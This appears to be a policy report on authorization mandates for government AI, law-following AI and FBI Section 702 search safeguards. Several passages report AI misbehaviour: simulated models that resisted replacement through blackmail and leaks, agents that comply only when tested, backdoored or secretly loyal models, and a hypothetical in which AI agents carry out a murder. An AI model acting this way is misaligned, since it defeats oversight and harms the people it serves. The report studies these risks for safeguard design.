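# Laws and Procurement Rules That Would Make Government AI Check for Legal Authority

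## What a duty to check for legal authority would require

An authorization mandate is a binding rule that requires an AI system used by a government to confirm a stated legal precondition before it acts. A legal precondition is something the law requires before an official act, such as a judge's warrant before a search or a superior's approval before a strike. Officials in the United States already face many such requirements. An authorization mandate would also require the software to find the warrant or approval before acting.

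The idea matters mainly for AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through software or machines as well as producing text. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, imagine AI investigators that apply for a search warrant and collect digital evidence under it, perhaps by hacking into the suspect's devices. The investigators then pass the evidence to AI prosecutors, which draft the complaint for human lawyers to approve. An authorization mandate is meant for cases in which someone tells such agents to skip the warrant.

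### Where official authority comes from

US officials, including the President, need a source of legal authority for each official act. During the Korean War, President Truman used an executive order to take over steel mills whose workers were in a dispute with the owners. According to the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held the seizure unconstitutional because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

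The Court applied the same principle to tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The government conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the case depended on whether a 1977 statute on economic emergencies gave him that power. Six justices held that it did not.

A statute that permits the act is thus the most general legal precondition. Three narrower preconditions recur in the laws that come closest to an authorization mandate.

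A warrant is a written order from a judge that permits officers to search, seize or arrest. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause, a sworn statement in support, and a particular description of the place to be searched and the persons or things to be seized. The judge must be independent of the investigation, or a "neutral and detached magistrate" in the phrase that the Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* (2026) quotes. According to the same report, requiring a particular description rules out general searches and stops officers from seizing one thing under a warrant that describes another. A warrant for one person's mailbox therefore does not authorize officers to read a colleague's.

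An appropriation is a law that lets the government spend public money for a stated purpose. For example, a draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), would provide $56,052,343,000 for the pay, allowances, travel and similar costs of Army personnel in the fiscal year ending September 30, 2027. The Navy has a separate line. Before spending, an official has to check that the appropriation covers the purpose and the period, and that money is left.

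The chain of command is the line of superiors through which orders pass. In the US armed forces, it runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, then to senior commanders and down to their subordinates. Where the law or a standing order reserves a decision for a certain rank, approval from anyone lower does not count.

Some of these preconditions are easier to verify than others. A warrant names a place and an appropriation states a sum, but whether a statute permits an act can be much harder to determine. The tariff case depended on two words, "regulate" and "importation," which are 16 words apart in the statute. Four appeals court judges and three Supreme Court justices disagreed with the majorities on their courts about what those words meant.

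### Having authority, recording it, confirming it

Suppose an investigator tells an AI agent to search a suspect's stored email. In the US, reading the contents generally requires a warrant. Three legal duties could apply to this search, and people who discuss government AI often treat them as one.

The duty to have authority already exists. A search without a warrant or an applicable exception is unlawful, whoever or whatever carries it out. But this duty does not stop the agent from opening the mailbox. A court may review the search months later, if the suspect learns of it and has a case in which to object. The tariffs show how long a ruling can take. President Trump imposed the first of them shortly after taking office in 2025, and on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that he had never had the authority to impose them.

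A duty to record would require the agent to log who asked for the search, which account it opened and what warrant, if any, it relied on. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, with the legal status of federal records. Such logs would help an inspector find the unlawful search afterwards but would not prevent it, because an agent could record "no warrant on file," read the mail anyway and still comply with the logging rule.

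Only a duty to confirm is an authorization mandate. Before opening the mailbox, the agent would have to find the warrant and establish that a judge issued it, that it is still in force, and that it covers this account and these messages. If any of these tests failed, the agent would not search. This testing is the authorization check. A person or a program can perform it, as long as the system cannot go ahead without the result. For example, a court clerk might compare the request with the warrant and then release a lock in the software.

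How strict such a rule is depends heavily on what "confirm" means. In the weakest version, the agent asks "Do you have a warrant?" and accepts a typed "yes." This would catch an investigator who forgot to get a warrant, but not one who lies about having one. In a stricter version, the agent fetches the warrant from the court's own records. Neither version has to require the agent to decide whether the judge was right about probable cause, so the task is far narrower than general legal judgment. It also leaves a lot out, since an agent with a valid warrant can still break other laws while carrying it out. The broader proposal for law-following AI would cover those violations too. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define law-following AI as AI agents designed to refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful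 ones.

The law now places duties on persons, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out, and AI agents are not persons. Unless that changes, "the system must confirm" has to mean that someone has a duty to build, buy or run only systems that do so. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) lists four candidates for that duty: whoever develops the agent, possesses it, deploys it or uses it. For the email search, the natural candidates are the company that sold the agent and the agency that runs it.

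### The law in force

No US law now in force appears to require general-purpose government AI to confirm legal authority. Forethought writes that general-purpose systems in the armed forces are "not specifically regulated at all." The closest laws cover particular acts, such as searching an intelligence database or identifying a face in a crowd.

Congress has had several bills before it in 2026, and even these mostly stop short. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three, all aimed at the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War:

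- Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would have a designated human commander keep ultimate authority over any use of force with AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. It would also make the department keep records of how it chose its targets. It combines a duty to have authority with a duty to record.
- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. That creates a legal precondition, but as MeriTalk describes the bill, nothing obliges the AI system to look for the approval.
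- Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would bar autonomous systems from lethal strikes without human authorization. This is the closest of the three, since a weapon that waits for a human's go-ahead is running a crude authorization check. It covers one kind of act, though, and the description does not have the weapon verify that the human was entitled to give the order.

Other proposals are further from a duty to check for legal authority. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A House bill on AI agents would set security standards for companies (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). A Senate bill of October 2026 would have the Secretary of Defense create reporting requirements and voluntary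 guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put guardrails on military AI into the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

### The instruments that could impose it

A government could write an authorization mandate into any of six kinds of instrument. The table lists them roughly from hardest to easiest to change, and describes US federal practice.

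| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can unmake it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress propose an amendment; three-quarters of the states ratify it | The same bodies, by another amendment | Every branch of government |
| Statute | Both houses and the President, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | The same bodies, by another statute; a court, if it is unconstitutional | Whomever it names: agencies, officials, companies |
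| Regulation | An agency with power from Congress to make rules, usually after public comment | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; a court | The agency and those it regulates |
| Executive order | The President | The same President or any later one; a court, if it lacks a legal basis | Executive agencies |
| Agency memorandum or directive | The head of an office or department | That official, a successor or the President | The agencies or staff under that office |
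| Contract clause | The agency and the company | The two parties, by agreement; it ends with the contract | Those two parties |

A statute is the obvious choice for a lasting rule, but passing one is slow. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* explains that each chamber passes its own version of the defense bill, negotiators agree on a compromise, and both chambers pass that text before it goes to the President to sign. Forethought sees an opening in defense and intelligence bills, because Congress has to pass them every year and adding a provision to them is easier than passing a separate law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only on condition that they follow the law, which an agency would have to prove through a specified evaluation before deploying them. Such a condition is easier to pass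 than a permanent statute, but if it is in an annual appropriation, it will ordinarily lapse with the fiscal year unless Congress says otherwise.

An executive order is quicker, but it needs its own legal basis and may require very little. Justice Hugo Black wrote in the steel case that the President's power to issue an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself," as the National Constitution Center quotes in *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) summarizes, sets up a voluntary framework under which developers may show the government advanced models before release, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

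An executive order can still change the terms of individual contracts. A 2025 order set out "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy, and the President's budget office then issued a memorandum, M-26-04, to put them into practice. According to The Government Contractor (2026), a journal for procurement lawyers, the memorandum told agencies to write the principles into every new solicitation and contract for a language model, and to add them to existing contracts, where practicable, before using any option to extend those contracts. Agencies also had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a way for staff to report outputs that broke the principles. The President could mandate authorization checks in the same way, and the contract for the email-searching agent would then require the check. A later President could revoke the order, but clauses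 already signed would stay in force until the parties changed them or the contracts ran out.

Agency directives are as fragile as orders, or more so. Forethought notes that the Pentagon could rescind its directive on autonomous weapons at any point. A contract clause binds only the company and the agency that signed it, so another supplier's agent might not check for legal authority at all. Even between those parties, some clauses add no check. An any-lawful-use term lets the government use a system for every purpose the law permits, without naming any legal authorization, such as a warrant, for the agent to look for.

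### Four questions to ask of any such rule

Existing laws that require approval before an official act differ on four points, which largely determine how useful a mandate modeled on them would be.

1. **Can software run the check?** Matching an account name and a date against a warrant is easy if the court keeps its warrants in a form that a program can read. Deciding whether the warrant's description covers a particular attachment is harder, and deciding whether an old statute permits a new kind of search is harder still.
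2. **What do emergencies excuse?** Many laws contain an emergency exception, which lets officials act first and seek approval afterwards, or not at all. If a kidnapper's email might reveal where the victim is, few people would want the agent to wait for a judge. But if the investigator who wants the search can also declare the emergency, the check gives way to anyone prepared to say the word.
3. **What follows a breach?** A court might exclude the emails from trial, or the agency might have to switch the agent off. Under some laws nothing much happens. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that penalties after the fact are weaker against government than against private parties, partly because legal immunities protect officials from suits.
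4. **What stops repeal?** The table gives part of the answer. Two features of drafting matter as well: a sunset, which is a date on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, and entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law.

If a mandate were repealed, the Fourth Amendment would still require the investigator to get a warrant to search the suspect's email, but the agent would no longer have to check for one.

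## The proposal that government AI agents refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues made the full case for law-following AI in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. They want AI agents that hold state power to refuse any order that would violate a core set of constitutional and criminal laws, whoever gives it. Their argument also supports the narrower authorization mandate.

### Why a loyal agent is dangerous

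The argument starts from the laws that restrain officials today. A soldier has a legal duty to disobey an order to commit murder, and civil servants have some legal protection if they refuse illegal orders. Officials who obey such orders risk prison. Two federal statutes make it a crime for them to deprive people of their constitutional rights, with a maximum penalty of death.

O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI agent loyal if it consistently acts for the benefit of its principal, the person whose instructions it carries out. They call a loyal agent with no built-in legal constraint an "AI henchman." It breaks the law whenever that helps its principal on balance. It can still be cautious, and they compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the drugs. But a henchman obeys the law only to the extent that breaking it might hurt its principal,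 which may be a weak constraint in government, where legal immunities shield many officials. The threat of prison also doesn't deter software, which has nothing to gain by testifying against its boss, and someone can erase its memory.

The main example from O'Keefe and colleagues builds on *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a president has absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within his exclusive constitutional authority. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised the case of a president who orders SEAL Team Six, a Navy special operations unit, to assassinate a political rival. O'Keefe and colleagues set their version in 2032. President Palmer, who is losing to Senator Stephens in several swing states, has an AI adviser pass the same order to "Cyber SEAL Team Six," a group of AI agents for sensitive cyber operations. The agents learn that Stephens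 will cross a bridge in a self-driving campaign bus. They hack the bus, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers, and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers dispute whether the ruling would protect Palmer, but she only has to think that it might. The order is illegal either way, and human soldiers would have had to refuse it.

Most abuses would be less dramatic. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine AI agents at the tax authority that pick the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision to do so.

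South Korea shows how much can depend on whether subordinates obey. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which can end martial law by majority vote. The army's special forces commander later testified that Yoon told him by phone to have lawmakers dragged out. The commander did not carry out the order, and within three hours of the declaration 190 members had voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

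This is good evidence that a leader who wants to seize power needs other people's cooperation, but weaker evidence that officials refuse illegal orders. The troops went to the Assembly, and some broke windows to get in. Many seem to have stalled rather than refused, and lawmakers and a crowd also helped stop the decree. Designing AI agents to follow the law would not reproduce that reluctance. A soldier can stall before deciding whether an order is lawful, but an agent that judged the martial law decree valid would carry it out at full speed. The agent would also have had to judge the decree's validity four months before the court did.

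O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule out a government without AI agents, but they think the public would lose real benefits, officials may need AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals would press ahead anyway. They prefer to treat agents as the law already treats job applicants. The law bars certain lawbreakers from the FBI and the armed forces, and it could also bar agents that have not shown that they follow the law.

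Another alternative is to rely on lawsuits. More than forty scholars debated this at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to the proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues, some participants thought that liability could discipline companies that use AI agents, perhaps under rules like those that make employers liable for their employees' wrongs. Others doubted it, partly because insurers would absorb the cost and insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity. Few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials, so the case for building legal limits into AI agents is stronger in government than in business.

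### Which laws, and in which jobs

O'Keefe and colleagues would not require AI agents to obey every law. They care far more about agents obeying the Constitution and laws against murder than laws against jaywalking. They leave the exact list open, but would probably include basic tort law, which covers injuries that people can sue over.

One reason to keep the list short is that legislators write many rules expecting patchy enforcement. Scholars at the workshop discussed what would happen if software monitored the whole internet for breaches of the EU's data protection law. Provisions that regulators rarely enforce would start to have effects that legislators never intended. This is a serious worry about software that polices citizens, but it applies less to rules that restrain the state, since few people want officers to keep getting away with unlawful searches.

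O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan feel strongly that AI agents should have to refuse illegal orders when used to exercise what they call the government's most coercive domestic powers: surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and incarceration. An agent that writes leaflets for national parks could be exempt.

The longer article also covers military and intelligence work, where refusal can itself cause harm. A weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target may get allied soldiers killed. The law of war requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and there is no formula for doing so. It mostly regulates how states use weapons and has few rules on how they design them. The proceedings suggest that design rules make sense where a state can't supervise an autonomous system closely enough for rules on its use to work.

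O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place the duty on AI agents themselves by treating them as "legal actors," which have duties but need not have rights. Some workshop participants feared that this would draw attention away from developers. Others pointed out that a fair ruling on whether an agent broke its duty might require giving it a lawyer or an appeal. The proceedings concede the second point but hold that agents could still have far fewer rights than people.

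Hernandez Delgado (2025) gives a more practical reply in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, pointing to working models in existing law. A Spanish investment fund is not a legal person, yet it can hold assets and pay fines in its own name, and it needs a regulator's permission to operate. The comparison helps with fines and licenses but less with the worry about developers, since a fund has human managers to hold responsible. An authorization mandate avoids the question if the duty falls on the agency or the supplier, as suggested earlier.

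### Orders of doubtful legality

Cyber SEAL Team Six is an easy case, because the order is plainly murder. In harder cases, an agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach wildly unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule, much as federal judges do when they apply state law on a point the state's courts have not settled. However, the agent should not conclude that an act is lawful because it expects a bribed judge to allow it or the president to issue a pardon.

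The agent also would not have to refuse whenever it had any doubt. Under the proposal, it might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal, and it should consult human lawyers in some situations. The proposal does not specify how much legal risk is acceptable.

Prediction also fails where no court is ever likely to rule, as with many legal limits on the executive branch. Hernandez Delgado warns that an agent that follows the letter of the law may find a technically legal way to cause the harm the law was meant to prevent. To follow the spirit of the law, the agent has to work out the law's purpose, which takes the kind of contested moral judgment that law-following was supposed to avoid. The best reply is probably that judges already make such judgments, and an agent that predicts their rulings can rely on them. But this only helps where courts are likely to rule, and someone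 still has to decide whether the agent should read statutes more by their wording or by their purpose.

The hardest problem is how agents should treat the president's interpretations of the law, which can bind the executive branch and are usually issued through the Justice Department. If agents must accept these interpretations, a president who wants to do something illegal only needs a compliant lawyer to write an opinion. If agents may reject them, Congress has arguably taken away part of the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan believe there are good arguments that Congress could do this. They want the argument to be "airtight" because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to executive power, but they have not yet provided one that is.

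Giving judges the final decision creates a different risk. If one district judge could change how every government AI agent reads a statute, one eccentric ruling would affect the whole government at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first.

Most of these difficulties shrink under an authorization mandate, since an agent needs no theory of interpretation to see that a warrant is missing.

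### Proof before deployment

The funding condition described in the previous section depends on a test of how well an agent follows the law, which someone would still have to develop. O'Keefe and colleagues would require a minimum score, and they suggest technical measures to back this up, such as chips that run only certified agents. They say perhaps the most significant objection to their plan is that a testing requirement might slow the government's adoption of AI. They are optimistic about answering this objection but have not yet shown how.

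Hernandez Delgado doubts that a certificate would mean much because of the risk of "performative compliance," in which an agent behaves lawfully during the test and stops once oversight weakens. Much of the evidence for this comes from work by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, who placed 16 leading models in simulated companies. The models had harmless goals, but they faced either replacement or a conflict between their goals and their employer's. Models from every developer took harmful actions in at least some runs, including blackmail and leaking confidential documents. Explicit instructions against this behavior reduced it but did not end it.

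These scenarios were artificial, and the explicit prohibitions were written instructions rather than training to follow the law. Still, the safety training the models had already received from their developers was not enough. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will obey any constraint, legal or otherwise. Hernandez Delgado points out that this leaves them without a technical reason to expect law to be easier to instill than other values. They can still say that law is a more legitimate choice. Hernandez Delgado proposes repeating the tests in varied conditions, monitoring agents after release, and keeping the power to restrict them or shut them down.

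No published test seems to have directly measured whether current models refuse unlawful orders from a government. The closest test that Hernandez Delgado describes is a 2025 study by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado at the Luxembourg Tech School. They gave eight language models 322 prompts that asked for help violating the law of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused more than 98%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained its refusals most often, in 80% of cases.

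Those numbers are high, but newer models have since replaced all four, and the prompts were openly illegal. The results also provide little evidence about authorization mandates. A model can identify an order to target civilians as unlawful from its text alone. But an order to search someone's email reads the same with or without a warrant, so an agent that refuses every openly criminal request could still carry out every unauthorized search.

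### Agents that apply the law selectively

An agent can also refuse acceptable orders because of who gives them. In an example O'Keefe and colleagues give from the workshop, an agent learns in training that men commit more violent crime than women, and so refuses a man's request that it would grant if a woman made it. Careful design and testing might catch this, since testers know which groups to compare.

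Deliberate favoritism is harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* distinguishes two ways to build it into a model. A backdoor makes the model act covertly when a particular trigger appears, such as a secret phrase that switches off its legal constraints. A secret loyalty needs no trigger, because training has led the model to advance someone's interests whenever it can.

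Suppose the AI tax agents were secretly loyal to the president. They might refuse to audit his donors unless every legal precondition was met, but audit his opponents without checking. Each refusal would be legally correct, so an evaluation that only checked refusals would find nothing wrong. To catch the bias, a tester would have to guess whom the agents favored and submit matched cases that differed only in whose interests were at stake.

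Experiments suggest that such tampering can survive inspection. In 2024, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its training data, and a team that could only question the model failed.

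Who runs the evaluation therefore matters. The federal bodies best placed to test these models, such as the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belong to the executive branch. They have much more reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company than for loyalty to the president. The executive branch also has leverage over developers through export licenses, antitrust enforcement and contracts. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. A company that depends on such contracts might build in what it thinks officials want without being asked.

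O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan do not say who should judge the government's proof that its agents follow the law. The Foundation for American Innovation would give the testing to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a similarly independent new body. Judging by the auditing experiment, whichever body does the testing would need the weights and training data, so the statute would have to require companies to provide them.

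## Court approval and search rules under the US foreign intelligence surveillance law

The FBI already uses software that prompts users for legal authority before it acts. Before the program will search certain intelligence data for an American's name, an agent must enter a reason and the name of the official who approved the search. The underlying rules come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 and its amendments. Congress wrote them for human searchers, but an agency that had to build an authorization check for AI would face many of the same problems.

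### Two kinds of court approval

FISA's original process resembles the one for an ordinary warrant. Except in emergencies, the government must get an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before it wiretaps someone or searches their property for intelligence purposes. Each order is for a specific target, and the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Software could check such an order much as it would check a warrant.

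Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, does not require a court order for each target. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court certifications stating the categories of intelligence they want, along with procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the results. The court approves the certifications and procedures, but officials choose the targets, who must be foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) puts the number of targets at nearly 350,000 a year. American phone and internet companies have to hand over the targets' communications. A program would have no individual court order to check, so it could only check whether an official had followed the procedures.

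Officials may not target Americans under Section 702. But when a foreign target emails someone in Ohio, the government collects the message, and an FBI agent can later find it with a US-person query, a search of Section 702 data using a term that identifies a US citizen, resident or organization. The FBI does not need a warrant for this. It receives data only on targets relevant to its own open national security investigations, so it can search only part of the collection. That part covered about 3% of targets in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

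### An FBI search, step by step

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes the search process in detail. The report comes from the Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General, an internal watchdog that also covers the FBI. Much of the process began as FBI policy. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 20, 2024 turned those policies into law and added new requirements.

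Every query has to meet a three-part standard. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must design the search so that it doesn't pull in much else. An agent who knows that foreign hackers have been emailing an engineer at a power company, for example, could probably justify searching for the engineer's email address. Searching for every employee would not meet the standard unless the agent had specific facts about each of them.

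| Step | What the rules require | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the data | The agent must opt in to Section 702 data | Leaves that data out unless the agent selects it |
| State the purpose | Foreign intelligence; the law bans searches solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions | Blocks the search if the agent selects "evidence of a crime only" |
| Label the term | The agent must say whether it identifies a US person | Asks the question and relies on the answer |
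| Justify the search | For a US person, the agent must write down the supporting facts | Requires text in a box before the search runs |
| Get approval | For a US person, an FBI supervisor or lawyer must approve first, unless the search could help avert a threat to life or serious injury; FBI policy accepts only lawyers | Requires the approver's name and the date |
| Get special approval | The Deputy Director must approve searches about politicians, political organizations and news media; a lawyer must approve searches about religious organizations and all batches of searches | Asks whether the term is sensitive and, if so, requires details of the approval |
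| Audit | DOJ must review every US-person query within 180 days | Keeps a log, which DOJ lawyers receive weekly |

The search program can stop a search, but it relies on what the agent types. Agents get approval on a separate form, which they file in a different system. Several FBI and DOJ staff wanted the form built into the search program, but the program is too old to allow it. An agent has to name an approver, but the program does not appear to look for the approval itself, so the check is only slightly stricter than accepting a typed "yes."

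The safeguards also depend on employees labeling searches and people correctly. In one case, an agent correctly listed seven searches on the approval form as involving news media, so the Deputy Director had to approve them. The FBI lawyer who handled the form did not point out this requirement. The agent then failed to mark the searches as sensitive in the program and ran them without that approval. Another employee had earlier labeled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a justification.

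The law also bars political appointees from approving sensitive or batch searches. Dan Bongino, who became Deputy Director in March 2025, was not a career FBI employee when he was chosen, but the FBI appointed him to a career position and so says the ban did not cover him. His predecessor, Paul Abbate, said that he had turned down several sensitive requests. Nobody can check this, because the FBI keeps no record of refusals. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General asked it to start keeping one, and the FBI replied that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The claim about privacy seems wrong to me, because an approver who never refuses is not much of a check, and only a record of refusals would reveal the problem.

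### Which changes worked

In 2018, the surveillance court found that the way the FBI was conducting searches violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Improper searches continued, and in 2020 and 2021 DOJ reported searches for members of Congress, people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Many violations were accidental. The FBI's programs searched Section 702 data unless the agent opted out, because the FBI did not want agents to miss a threat. In mid-2021 the FBI made agents opt in instead, and the number of searches dropped sharply within months. The court wrote in April 2022 that this change was the "only apparent explanation" for the drop. The change may thus have done more than years of training and reminders, even though most agents did not have to do anything.

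The FBI has tried three versions of the justification box. In 2019 it let agents pick a reason from a menu, and the court doubted that this amounted to a statement of facts. In 2021 it made agents write their own explanation before they could see the results, but some found ways to read the results without writing anything. In September 2023 it moved the box ahead of the search, which closed those gaps. The share of DOJ-reviewed queries that failed the three-part standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and less than 1% in the year after the 2024 act. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General believes the box helped by making agents think before they search, but so many rules changed in those years that the office could not measure the effect of any one change.

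Congress had already tried a narrow court-approval rule. From 2018, the FBI needed an order from the surveillance court before it could read the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. It never applied for one, although DOJ reported several violations. When DOJ reported that the FBI had run no such searches on Americans in a three-month period, the court said that this "strains credulity." In 2024, Congress banned nearly all searches of this kind, and the software now blocks them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no reports of improper ones since, which suggests that the block works, but an agent who wants evidence of a crime can still get around it by selecting "foreign intelligence" as the purpose.

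The official counts of US-person queries by the FBI run from December to November:

| Year ending in November | US-person queries |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

A single investigation into foreign hackers attacking US infrastructure caused most of the jump in 2021. Other accounts give up to 3.4 million queries for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022, apparently because they include repeated searches for the same term, which the table leaves out.

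The published totals of FBI searches rose by more than a third in 2025, but the FBI also began that year to record some searches it had never counted before. The totals don't show how much of the increase came from that change. Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) treats the increase as a sign that the FBI is searching Americans' data more, which may be right.

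### What the official reviews found

Congress ordered the Inspector General's review in the 2024 act, and it covered April 20, 2024 to April 20, 2025. The Inspector General's staff interviewed 26 people, read court opinions and audit records, and watched demonstrations of the search programs. They relied on assessments of individual searches by the DOJ lawyers who audit the FBI and represent the government before the surveillance court, and did not make their own.

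Those lawyers had examined about 9,089 US-person queries and found 127 that broke the rules, which puts compliance at 98.6%. (This total includes repeated searches, so it doesn't match the yearly counts.) Only 68 failed the three-part standard:

- 37 had typing errors. A misspelled address usually belongs to someone the agent has no reason to search for.
- 13 were broader than they should have been, mostly because the agent left out a limit that the approver had agreed to, such as a type of case.
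- 18 lacked enough facts to justify the search.

Most of the other violations involved missing approvals. In 49 cases, agents had not obtained a lawyer's approval, and 23 of these came in the first two months after the law began requiring it.

An authorization check that matched each search against the approved form could have caught many of these errors. It would detect a misspelled name, a missing limit or a missing approval without legal judgment. The 18 searches with too few facts are harder to check because someone has to decide whether the facts are good enough.

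The high compliance rate has limits as evidence. The auditors review every search that agents label as a US-person query, but only samples of the rest. They reviewed 10,667 searches that agents had labeled as not involving Americans and found 64 that did. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also warned that one year was too short to conclude that the FBI's problems were over.

Staff of the oversight board, which advises on privacy in counterterrorism, reached a similar conclusion in an April 2026 report. The board did not vote on the report because it lacked enough members. The staff put compliance at 98.5% for April to November 2024 and judged that the reforms were working so far. They also reported that sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, so requiring senior approval does not necessarily make such searches rarer.

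DOJ's legal duty to audit every US-person query was due to end by April 20, 2026. The Inspector General urged DOJ to keep auditing after that, and FBI Director Kash Patel later told Congress that the FBI had a "continuous double audit," according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*.

### Searches that agents no longer run

Some FBI and DOJ staff worry that the rules now discourage proper searches. They told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General about "audit fatigue" among agents, who must fill in a long form, wait for a lawyer and then answer questions from two sets of auditors. Agents reportedly call the consequences of a mistake "FISA jail". Since many searches return nothing, an agent may decide that a search isn't worth the trouble.

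If so, the FBI could miss a threat. However, the evidence that employees are reluctant to run searches is mostly secondhand. None of the interviewed employees who run them said they were reluctant themselves. The penalties have also been mild. Of more than 800 cases that the FBI decided between June 2023 and November 2024, it found negligence in six, and those employees lost access until they completed more training. Searches fell from 57,094 to 5,518 in one year, but nobody has studied why. Agents may have stopped running useless searches, useful ones or both.

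Software might reduce the burden of complying with the search rules. The FBI's auditors have developed a "Query Assistant" that scores a proposed search as low, medium or high risk. It can recognize a US phone number that an agent has labeled as foreign, and it compares the search with past violations. Some staff fear that agents will respond to a high score by abandoning a proper search rather than fixing its description. The developers were also exploring machine learning to help agents write their justifications. That could save time, but if writing a justification is useful mainly because it makes agents think, a program that writes it for them may remove most of the benefit.

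### The filter that did not count as a search

The most serious failure involved searches that the software did not classify as searches. The FBI's main program had a filter for narrowing results. An agent could look up a foreign target's email account, open a list of the people who had written to it, select an American and read only that person's messages. The program treated this as sorting, so it did not require a reason or an approver, and it kept no record.

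DOJ lawyers learned of the filter around August 2024 and told the surveillance court. They concluded that each use was a separate query. They thought most uses would probably have met the three-part standard, because the filter only narrowed a search the agent had already run. But where an agent had picked out an American, the agent had probably searched without the approval, written justification and record that the law requires. Without the records, nobody could go back and check. The FBI switched off the filter in early 2025, rebuilt it to include the usual questions, and restored it later that year with DOJ's agreement.

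Supporters of Section 702 see this mostly as a technical dispute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) points out that officials had not originally regarded narrowing the results as a new search. This argument has some merit because the agent already had lawful access to the full set. But the filter let agents single out an American, which the 2024 act was meant to control.

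Unlogged uses of the filter also weaken the compliance figures. The 98.6% rate covers only searches that the program logged as US-person queries, so it excludes those uses, as did the yearly counts.

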